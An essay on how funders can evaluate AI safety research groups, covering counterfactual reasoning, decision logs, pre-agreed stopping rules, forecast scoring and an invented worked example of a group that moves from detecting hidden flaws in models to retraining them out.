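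A group can learn well without making AI any safer. For example, it might drop three methods in four years, each time promptly and for a good reason, and keep an excellent log, even though none of the methods worked and nobody outside the group heard about them.

But learning does make success more likely if the group is working on something that can succeed. Suppose that each method it might try has an independent 10% chance of working. A group that recognizes failure quickly has time to try four during a grant, while a slower group tries two. Their chances of finding at least one that works are

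1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34 and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19

The quicker group will still fail about two times in three. A funder that makes one grant may therefore see a quick learner fail or a slow one succeed. A funder that makes 20 grants should expect about seven successes if all of them go to quick learners and about four if all go to slow ones, so it has good reason to look for groups that learn quickly.

This argument depends on the 10% figure. If the group has chosen a problem that doesn't matter, or one that nobody can solve yet, it has no chance of finding a method that makes AI safer, and four attempts are no better than two. The funder can't tell from records of learning whether the group has chosen such a problem, so someone also has to judge the agenda.

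A failed method can still be useful to other people. Google DeepMind's team published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, so other researchers could take them into account. When MIRI kept results private, fewer people could learn from its mistakes. If a group's method fails, a funder can still get some evidence that the work was useful by asking who else changed course because of what the group learned.

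### Counterfactuals and the choice between groups

Patton's 2010 table calls counterfactuals "meaningless" under complexity, but a funder with $1 million and two good applicants can't do without them. It needs to compare

(what A would achieve with the grant − what A would achieve without it)

with the same difference for B. Suppose A is a famous group of 20 whose other donors would replace the money, and B is a group of three that would close. A may have contributed far more to the field, yet the grant could still do more good at B.

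Defenders of Patton can fairly reply that his stated objection is to "simple counterfactuals". An evaluator who tried to describe the whole field of AI safety without MIRI would be guessing. On this reading, Patton does not object to a funder comparing two budgets. But "meaningless" is then the wrong word, because the counterfactual is only very hard to estimate.

Patton also offers an alternative. The evaluator can infer the best explanation from patterns in what happened, or use contribution analysis to check whether the evidence supports the claim that a programme helped and whether anything else could explain the result. For example, if a regulator adopted a test that closely resembled the group's own soon after meeting its researchers, the evaluator could reasonably conclude that the group contributed. But this conclusion still implies that the regulator would probably have done something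 different without the group, so it is a counterfactual claim without a number. It also doesn't show how much the group contributed, which a funder needs to know when choosing what to fund.

A funder can ask a fairly modest counterfactual question: what would happen without its grant? In 2016 Open Philanthropy knew that MIRI expected $1.6–2 million in revenue without its support, planned to spend $1.8–2 million and had at least $2.4 million in reserve. MIRI could therefore have carried on at its existing size, so extra money would mainly pay for growth. Open Philanthropy also asked whether MIRI's new researchers would otherwise have done more good elsewhere, and guessed that they generally would not. These judgments were rough but meaningful. Open Philanthropy could not estimate how much the extra research would reduce the risk from AI.

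Even the modest version can go wrong, because it depends on what other donors do. Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for rapid growth, but MIRI (2016) planned to double its research team again with other donors' help. Four years later, MIRI expected $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and got $300,000.

An embedded evaluator will probably know which projects a group would cut if it lost a grant, but both the evaluator and the group have an interest in making the cuts sound painful. Evaluators embedded in different groups will also have developed different measures, so their reports will be hard to compare. A funder choosing between groups would do better to ask them all the same few questions and have the same people read the answers. Open Philanthropy's committee had this advantage, since its members weighed several groups against one budget.

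MIRI faced the same question from its donors after it turned to policy and communication. A reader commenting on its update at the end of 2024 asked why anyone should support MIRI over other groups when it had barely described its work that year. A staff member replied that MIRI had spent much of the year hiring and setting up new teams, and that it was reasonable for donors to wait for a proper appeal. MIRI did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research would support the new work. Those funders could have learned from a good decision log why MIRI had changed, but they would still have had to compare it with other policy groups.

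### The agenda, the decisions and the contribution

A funder can judge a group's agenda, its decisions or its overall contribution. Judging the agenda means asking whether work on this problem, by this method, is likely to make AI safer. Judging the decisions means asking whether the group chose sensibly given what it knew at the time. The overall contribution is everything the group has added that would not otherwise exist, including people it trained and ideas that others took up.

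These judgments can conflict. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had a low opinion of MIRI's agenda but funded it, largely because of MIRI's contribution. In its published reasons, Open Philanthropy wrote much less about how MIRI decided what to study, which became very important the following year, when MIRI started a new line of research.

A funder can learn more about a group's decisions than about anything else from developmental evaluation, because the decision log records the reasons for them. Someone other than the evaluator should judge whether the group chose well.

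A funder can learn something about the agenda from developmental evaluation. The log will show whether experiments keep failing, or whether a promised demonstration is a year late. But only people who know the field can judge whether the problem is worth solving. Open Philanthropy's experience suggests that even they may be unsure, since it needed twelve reviewers to reach a verdict and still called it tentative.

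Developmental evaluation is least useful to the funder for judging the group's contribution. An evaluator working inside the group can record that a developer asked for its software or that a former employee started a new organization. But much of the group's effect happens elsewhere and later, and the evaluator can't tell from there what would have happened without the group. The funder would learn more by asking the developers who were supposed to use the work.

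How much weight a funder should give each judgment depends on what it is deciding. If it is renewing a grant to a group that will probably change its agenda within a year, it should give most weight to the group's decisions, because the current agenda may not last as long as the grant. If it is paying for one method it wants other laboratories to adopt, the agenda matters more. Its own donors will mostly want to know about the contribution. The funder should still check the agenda before every grant, because good decisions about how to pursue a goal have little value if the goal is worthless.

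### Principles that stay the same

Funders can judge a group whose agenda keeps changing by something that stays the same. Principles-focused evaluation uses the principles people say they follow. Patton considers it the most significant development in developmental evaluation since his 2010 book. He recommends it for sets of programmes that share principles but apply them differently to suit their own clients. Evaluators study how each programme applied a principle and what resulted, then compare the cases.

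A funder could extend this to a single group over time, treating each agenda as a separate case. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team now tries the simplest methods first, a principle it could follow whether it was detecting harmful requests or studying models that reason at length. An evaluator could check whether the team had followed the principle across several projects and whether doing so had saved time.

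Both checks are necessary because a group can faithfully follow a bad principle. "Publish everything at once" is easy to obey but could spread dangerous information. The evaluator needs evidence about results as well as behaviour. For alignment research, the evidence about results will again mostly concern early steps, such as whether a method worked, rather than the eventual benefit.

Vague principles are a bigger problem. MIRI's principle of dropping any belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong is admirable, but almost any history would fit it. If MIRI drops an agenda, it is following the principle, and if it keeps one, it can say that the agenda has not turned out to be wrong. A funder could ask for something more definite:

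| Vague principle | A version that a funder could check |
| --- | --- |
| We follow the evidence | Before each large experiment, we write down what result would make us stop |
| We work on what matters most | Every six months, we compare our agenda with two alternatives and record why we kept or changed it |
| We are open about failure | We show a named outsider every result that led us to drop a method |

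Google DeepMind's two-week limit on curiosity-driven exploration is already a principle of this kind, because anyone with the dates could check whether the team keeps to it. Precise rules also have drawbacks. Two weeks may be too short for some ideas, and a team can compare its agenda with two alternatives chosen because they were hopeless. Patton wants people to interpret principles to suit their circumstances, which a precise rule makes difficult.

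A group should be able to change a principle that isn't working. But if it can do so whenever it likes, the funder has no fixed standard to judge it by. A reasonable compromise would be for the group to announce the change in writing, and for the funder to judge earlier work by the old version.

### When the funder changes its mind

Funders can misuse developmental evaluation too. Patton calls it "bait and switch" when funders ask for a developmental evaluation and then demand a summative report halfway through.

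By then it may be too late to produce a good verdict. The evaluator may have changed the measures several times and helped to redesign the work, and there may be no baseline for the current version. The team has also spent a year telling the evaluator about its mistakes, on the understanding that this was to help the team improve. If the evaluator now uses those conversations to write a verdict, the team will be right to feel cheated, and probably won't be as frank with the next evaluator.

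Patton advises evaluators to explain the approach well and to keep renewing the funder's commitment, because initial enthusiasm fades. This is sensible, but Patton treats the funder's demand mainly as a misunderstanding. Sometimes the funder has a new director who never agreed to the arrangement, or a board that has always needed a verdict and has only just realized that it won't get one. Explaining developmental evaluation better would not give that board the verdict it needs.

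The funder would do better to ask the board, before the first payment, what it will have to decide when the grant ends and what evidence it would accept. If the board wants to know whether a method works, the funder should pay a separate evaluator and arrange baseline measurements at the start. If the board changes its mind later, it can still commission a summative evaluation of whatever the group is doing then, but it should give the group notice and choose someone other than the embedded evaluator.

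### What the funder should read

A funder who pays for an evaluator may expect to read the evaluator's notes, but this could easily leave it knowing less. Suppose that half of all groups have a serious problem with their agenda, and that an evaluator finds out only if the researchers mention it. If they would confide in the evaluator in 80% of those groups, the chance that a group with no such problem in its notes nevertheless has one is

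(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

or 17%. Now suppose that the funder reads the notes, and that because of this, researchers would speak up in only 20% of the groups with a problem. The chance rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

or 44%, which is hardly better than the 50% the funder started with. The team also loses, because its evaluator no longer hears about the problems either.

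The real percentages are unknown, and some researchers would be frank with anyone. A funder with a reputation for supporting groups that admit failure would presumably do less damage by reading the notes. But researchers know that even a generous funder has to turn some groups down.

Complete secrecy is a poor answer because the funder would have to trust the evaluator's summary. Open Philanthropy's handling of logical induction in 2016 suggests a compromise. When MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential, Dewey and Christiano heard the result in person and wrote reviews for the funder. The funder got an informed opinion without MIRI having to release the result before it was ready. Open Philanthropy also withheld the names of the reviewers whose comments it published, which made it easier for them to be blunt.

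A funder could apply the same idea to an embedded evaluator's records. The evaluator's notes on conversations would stay with the team, except for notes on any attempt to suppress a finding. The decision log would go to a reader trusted by both sides, who could check it against the original data and report to the funder on how the group makes decisions. The funder would see the log entries for major changes of agenda, but only some months after each decision. By then the group would have had time to act on the bad news, and the funder could judge its response as well as the failure.

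The group and the funder should agree on these terms before the evaluator starts taking notes, so that researchers who admit a method is failing already know who will read about it.

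## A worked example: one grant, one agenda change, three verdicts

The group in this example and its results are invented. The group has 12 staff, spends $3 million a year and holds a 24-month grant to build a detector of hidden flaws in AI models. A hidden flaw is a bad behaviour that ordinary tests miss, such as writing insecure code only for users who mention a certain company. The detector is meant to read a model's internal activity and flag any such flaw, so that the developer can hold the model back.

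The group hires a full-time embedded evaluator for $180,000 a year, which is 6% of its budget. To break even, the evaluator has to make the rest of the money achieve about 6.4% more (1 / 0.94 ≈ 1.064). A half-time evaluator, at 3%, needs an improvement of about 3.1%. These cost estimates may be too low. USAID put the cost of its pilots at $600,000 to $1.7 million over two years, including travel and technical support, which would be 10% to 28% of this group's $6 million.

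### The decision log

Several organizations publish templates for recording decisions. *Architectural Decision Record Framework* (2025), the UK government's guidance for people who design public-sector computer systems, has fields for a title, date, status, context, decision, consequences, people consulted and supporting documents. USAID's monthly report form for developmental evaluators has a space for "roads taken and not taken". Neither has a field for a probability or a dissenting opinion. A research group needs both, because readers can't tell much about how well the group decided without knowing how confident people were and who disagreed.

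The invented group's log has four main entries.

| Month written | Expectation | Probability | Test date | Result | Decision | Dissent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The detector catches at least 14 of 20 planted flaws and wrongly flags at most 2 of 20 clean models | 70% | Month 8 | Caught 7, wrongly flagged 4 | Month 9: switch to retraining, with at most 20% of staff time left on the detector | One researcher wants three more months on the detector |
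| 9 | Retraining removes at least 10 of 20 planted flaws from small models | 60% | Month 12 | Removed 12 | Try models ten times larger | None |
| 12 | Retraining removes at least 10 of 20 planted flaws from the larger models | 30% | Month 16 | Removed 4 | Finish the method for small models, and publish the failure as well | Two researchers think small models no longer matter |
| 16 | An outside laboratory reproduces the result on small models | 80% | Month 19 | Reproduced | Seek a new grant to find out why larger models resist | The evaluator would first ask developers whether they want the method |

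For the main test, another laboratory plants flaws in 20 models, leaves 20 clean and doesn't tell the group which are which. The detector had done well on models the group prepared itself, but it fails this test in month 8 because it has learned to recognize traces of the group's method of planting flaws, and the other laboratory uses a different one.

In month 9 the evaluator writes an options memo, which sets out the reasons, benefits and risks of each possible course. USAID's *Developmental Evaluation in Practice* (2017) recommends this format. The group could repair the detector, give up on hidden flaws or try to retrain models to remove the flaws, whether or not anyone had found them. It chooses retraining, which is a new method for the same problem. The researcher who disagrees thinks that a detector trained on more varied flaws would pass. Her reason is in the log, so the group would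 have known what to try next if retraining had failed too.

The first entry also records that, if the detector had passed, the group would have spent the rest of the grant adapting it to larger models. This line is quick to write and shows readers that the result could have changed the decision, so the switch looks like learning rather than drift.

Under the UK guidance, teams should review and update their records regularly. That suits engineers, who mainly want to know which decisions are in force. In this group's log, an update could erase an expectation that a reviewer needs to see, so the group adds new entries and never edits old ones.

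The group also books the other laboratory before it writes down the test date. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) shows why. GiveWell had forecast a 60% chance that its best estimate of a water-treatment grant's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level in April 2023. By then there was too little new data to update the estimate, so nobody could score the forecast. GiveWell also found that its staff and the organizations it works with were often optimistic about timelines.

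### A stopping rule agreed in advance

Before the first payment, the group and its funder agree that if the detector fails the month-8 test, at most 20% of staff time will stay on the old agenda from month 10. With 12 staff, that is 2.4 people. Over the remaining 15 months, at least 144 of the group's 180 person-months would go to other work.

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, calls such conditions "kill criteria". Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals* (2023), to which she contributed, gives the example of developing a product unless it misses certain benchmarks within two months. The group's rule contains both a state and a date, as the best criteria do according to a summary of her interview with Coaching for Leaders.

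Experiments have produced mixed results on how well these rules work. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways to stop people pouring money into losing projects. One of the most effective was to set minimum targets that would force a change of policy if people missed them. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, 1997) studied senior executives deciding whether to withdraw a failing product, and found that committing in advance to a stopping rule they had set themselves did little to help. Better information did not help much either, apparently because managers distorted it to make the product look more successful.

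Neither paper studied scientists, so the invented group shouldn't rely on willpower. It agrees on the rule with its funder, and an outside laboratory decides whether the detector has passed. Someone other than the director who chose the detector could also run the month-9 meeting. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested this kind of separation in a working organization and found conditional support for it.

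It makes sense to cap the work at 20% rather than stop it altogether, because the test might have been unfair to the detector and two people can check that at modest cost. Simonson and Staw also found that people gave up losing projects more readily when a bad outcome was less threatening. Under this rule, researchers move to new work after a failed test, and nobody loses a job.

Drug trials have a similar arrangement. The International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates drug regulation between countries, has drafted a guideline on adaptive trials, in which researchers may change the design midway. Eglovitch (2025) reports in *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials* that researchers must plan these changes in advance and base them on accumulating data. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is still a draft and not for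 implementation. Slides from the European Medicines Agency mention "non-binding" rules for stopping a trial that looks futile. A non-binding rule would suit the group too, provided anyone who overrides it has to write down why.

But a trial's designers can list the possible changes before they start. In month 1, the invented group could say when it would reconsider the detector and what result would count against the detector, but it could not list retraining as a possible change because it had not yet thought of that option.

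### Scoring the four forecasts

The usual score for forecasts like these is the mean squared error, or Brier score. Count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, take the difference from the stated probability, square it and average. The four outcomes were no, yes, no and yes, so the group's score is

((0.7 − 0)² + (0.6 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)²) / 4 = (0.49 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.195

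Lower is better. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so the group did a little better than that.

The funder can learn almost nothing about the group's skill from this. If all four events had been coin tosses, the same forecasts would have scored 0.195 or better in four of the 16 equally likely combinations of outcomes, so the group would do at least this well by luck a quarter of the time. One different result could also have reversed the comparison, since the score would have been 0.345 if the outside laboratory had failed to reproduce the method.

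*Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (2008) gives an exact expression for how much such a score varies by chance. A simple version will do here. If the group's probabilities were exactly right, its score would average 0.205 in the long run, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 per forecast. For the advantage over 0.25 to be twice its standard error, the group would need

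(2 × 0.183 / 0.045)² ≈ 66 forecasts

which at two a year would take 33 years. It would probably need more, since forecasts about one line of research tend to succeed or fail together.

A large funder can do better. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports on 743 scored predictions by Open Philanthropy's staff about their grants. The average score was 0.217, and the staff were well calibrated overall, meaning that events happened about as often as they predicted. However, predictions made with more than 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight of these, so even this organization can't be sure that its staff are overconfident at that level.

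The group should still write down its probabilities, because choosing between 70% and 40% makes a researcher think about what might go wrong, and colleagues who choose very different numbers can discuss why.

### Three verdicts on the same 24 months

By month 24, the group has a retraining method that works on small models and has published an account of the method's failure on larger ones, but it has no detector.

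Judged by the original goal, the group failed. This verdict is accurate, and anyone who was waiting for a detector needs to know it. But it doesn't account for the group acting on the month-8 result, and a funder might even prefer a group that had ignored the failure. In experiments reported in *Staying the Course*, by Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, observers thought people who stuck with a doubtful course were more trustworthy, and entrusted them with 29% more money. The paper's title describes such people as "trusted and trustworthy", so the observers' trust may have been justified. Funders reading about an agenda change should be aware of this tendency.

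The group succeeded by the standard of its final goal. In month 16 it promised a method that would remove at least half of the planted flaws from small models and that another laboratory could reproduce. The method met both conditions. But it had already removed 12 of 20 flaws by month 12, so only the reproduction was in doubt when the group set this goal, and the group thought a successful reproduction was 80% likely. A month earlier, the goal had been to make the method work on larger models, and the group would have failed by that standard.

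The log supports a more mixed verdict. The group changed course within a month of a bad result. It tried retraining on small models before spending money on large ones, and admitted it when the method failed on the large ones. But it was slower to follow its own rule. Three people, or 25% of the staff, were still working on the detector in months 10 and 11, until the evaluator noticed.

The log also shows a worse mistake, which judging the group against either goal would miss. For seven months the group tested its detector only on flaws it had planted itself. Testing it on five models from another laboratory in month 3 would have given the group a strong hint. A premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and asks why, might have suggested such a test. Wharton describes a technology company that used one to work out what to watch for in a new analytics system. The group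 responded well to the evidence but was slow to seek it, so a funder who renews the grant could reasonably insist on an earlier outside test next time.

Each verdict concerns a different thing: a promised product, a delivered product and a series of decisions. None of them settles whether retraining small models makes anyone safer.

### A second group without a log

Suppose a second group had an identical grant, produced the same method and gave the same account of how the method failed on larger models. Like the first group, it did not produce a detector. The second group kept no log. In its final report, it explains that the researchers realized early on that detectors were unreliable and moved to retraining because it was more promising.

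The funder can compare what the two groups produced, and neither comes out ahead. Experts can rerun both methods. The funder can also reconstruct some of the second group's history, because the outside laboratory knows when it ran the main test, and the dates on the group's code show roughly when work on retraining began.

The funder can't tell what the second group expected from that test, or whether a pass would have made any difference. Perhaps the group reasoned as the first one did, or perhaps its director had wanted to work on retraining since month 5 and the failed test was a convenient excuse. The final report would read much the same either way, and its writers might sincerely believe it. Interviews would help if a former member remembered an argument, though hindsight makes such memories unreliable.

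The missing log doesn't show that the second group decided badly, and a fair funder should give both groups equal credit for their results. But the funder has more reason to trust the first group with an open-ended grant, because it can see from that group's log how the group behaves when a method fails. It could offer the second group a shorter grant that requires a log, then compare the groups again.

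### The adviser and the reviewer

The embedded evaluator keeps the log, checks staff time against the rule and advises the group. The log shows that the evaluator recommended retraining in month 9. Someone who helped make a choice shouldn't judge it, so the funder appoints a separate reviewer, who reads the log in month 20. By then all four results are in, and the funder still has four months to decide about renewal. The reviewer needs about ten days, which at $1,200 a day costs $12,000, or 0.2% of the grant.

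As in the arrangement borrowed from Scriven, the reviewer judges the group's results before opening the log. The reviewer then reads the log one entry at a time, covering the result and everything after it. For each entry, the reviewer asks whether the expectation was reasonable, whether the test could have changed anyone's mind, and what the group should do if the test fails. The reviewer uncovers the result and the decision only after answering these questions.

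Covering up the results is a little laborious, but it keeps them from influencing how reviewers judge the original decision. Baron and Hershey (1988) quote a remark by Edwards that a decision is a bet, so its quality depends on the stakes and the odds rather than on how it turned out. A reviewer who knows that the detector failed will find it hard not to see 70% as foolish. One who doesn't know might think that 70% was fair, and still ask why nobody had tried an outside laboratory's models sooner.

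The reviewer also checks the entries against the test data and speaks privately to the researchers who dissented. Expecting these checks should affect the group from the start. Simonson and Staw found that people were less likely to persist with losing projects when they expected others to judge their decision process rather than the results.

USAID recommends that an embedded evaluator have an independent support team, with weekly meetings at which someone challenges the evaluator's assumptions. A group of 12 can't afford a team, but an hour-long phone call every two weeks with one experienced evaluator from elsewhere might be enough.

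### Ways to cheat

The cheapest way to cheat is to make easy forecasts. Suppose the group adds six predictions that it will do routine things, such as publish a paper or hold its annual meeting, gives each a 95% chance, and does all six. Its average score becomes

(0.78 + 6 × 0.0025) / 10 ≈ 0.08

which looks slightly better than the 0.086 that Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports for superforecasters, people with excellent records at prediction, on quite different questions. Prieto acknowledges a milder form of this problem at Open Philanthropy, where staff chose and usually scored their own predictions. They might have picked easy events or given themselves the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without noticing.

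As *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* argues, a score means little without something sensible to compare it with, and always saying 50% is not a very helpful comparison. An outsider could give probabilities for the same events before seeing the group's. The Brier skill score, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, is then

1 − (the group's score / the outsider's score)

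If the outsider says 50% for each of the four real forecasts and 95% for each of the six easy ones, adding the easy ones doesn't change the group's skill score of 0.22. GiveWell has posted some of its forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site where anyone can make a rival prediction. An alignment group could do the same with forecasts that reveal nothing sensitive.

A group might also write its log to please the funder, admitting only minor mistakes, leaving out serious disagreements and adding backdated predictions that turned out to be right. The group can rule out backdating by emailing each entry to the reviewer on the day it is written, with the reviewer opening none of them until month 20. The interviews with dissenters give some protection against the other problems, but a group determined to deceive could still hold its real arguments elsewhere, and a reviewer with ten days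 might not find out. Researchers also have less reason to write for the funder's approval if the funder doesn't read the whole log itself.

This design doesn't protect the funder from a group that decides well but achieves nothing useful. The invented group may be one. If no developer releases models small enough for its method, the group will have used its forecasts, rule and dissents carefully to produce something nobody needs. The evaluator raised this question in month 19, which was rather late. The funder should ask the reviewer for separate verdicts on the group's decisions and the worth of its results, and shouldn't average them. It should also ask some developers what the results are worth.

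### Cheaper options

The group could do much of this without an embedded evaluator. The table leaves out the month-20 reviewer, whose fee is the same in every case.

| Option | Cost per year | Share of budget | What the group loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-time evaluator | $180,000 | 6% | |
| Half-time evaluator | $90,000 | 3% | Some decisions made on the evaluator's days off |
| Outside critic, one day a month | $14,400 | 0.5% | Most informal discussions, and daily pressure to keep the log |
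| Log alone, two hours a month for two people | About $7,000 in staff time | 0.2% | Anyone to ask awkward questions |

The log alone is fairly practical to keep. *The Architecture Decision Record (ADR) Framework* (2025), in which UK officials describe how they designed their template, says that teams most wanted a format that was easy to copy, and that the aim was "to make decisions visible, not to add bureaucracy". Four one-page entries in two years would not burden anyone, but people may still stop writing them when a deadline approaches.

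A full-time evaluator's value depends mostly on whether the group abandons a bad method sooner. Over 24 months, the evaluator costs as much as about 17 of the group's 288 person-months, or 6%. If the agenda change moves 80% of the staff, or 9.6 people, from worthless work to useful work, a full-time evaluator has to bring the change forward by about 1.8 months to cover the cost, and a half-time evaluator by about 0.9 months.

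The evaluator did not make the bad news arrive any sooner. Its date depended on the outside laboratory, and the rule determined the response, so neither required anyone embedded in the team. An evaluator who had insisted in month 1 on a trial with another laboratory's models in month 3 might have saved five months, worth almost three times the evaluator's salary. But an outside critic could have made the same suggestion for $1,200 after spending one day reading the original plan.

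A funder with technical staff could take on part of the critic's job. At ARPA-E, the US government's agency for ambitious energy research, programme directors have the authority and the duty to recommend ending projects that fall short, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). *Know when to fold 'em* (2020) adds that ARPA-E staff can also shrink or expand a project's budget or timeline midway, whereas most public funders intervene very little after making a grant. This lets someone who understands the work and has no attachment to the method stop a project. But it also gives researchers a strong reason to hide disappointing test results from the person who controls their funding.

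The log, the rule and an outside critic look like the best place for this group to start, and together they cost less than 1% of the budget. The group should consider a half-time evaluator if the critic keeps finding that the log has no entries for the weeks when people made up their minds.
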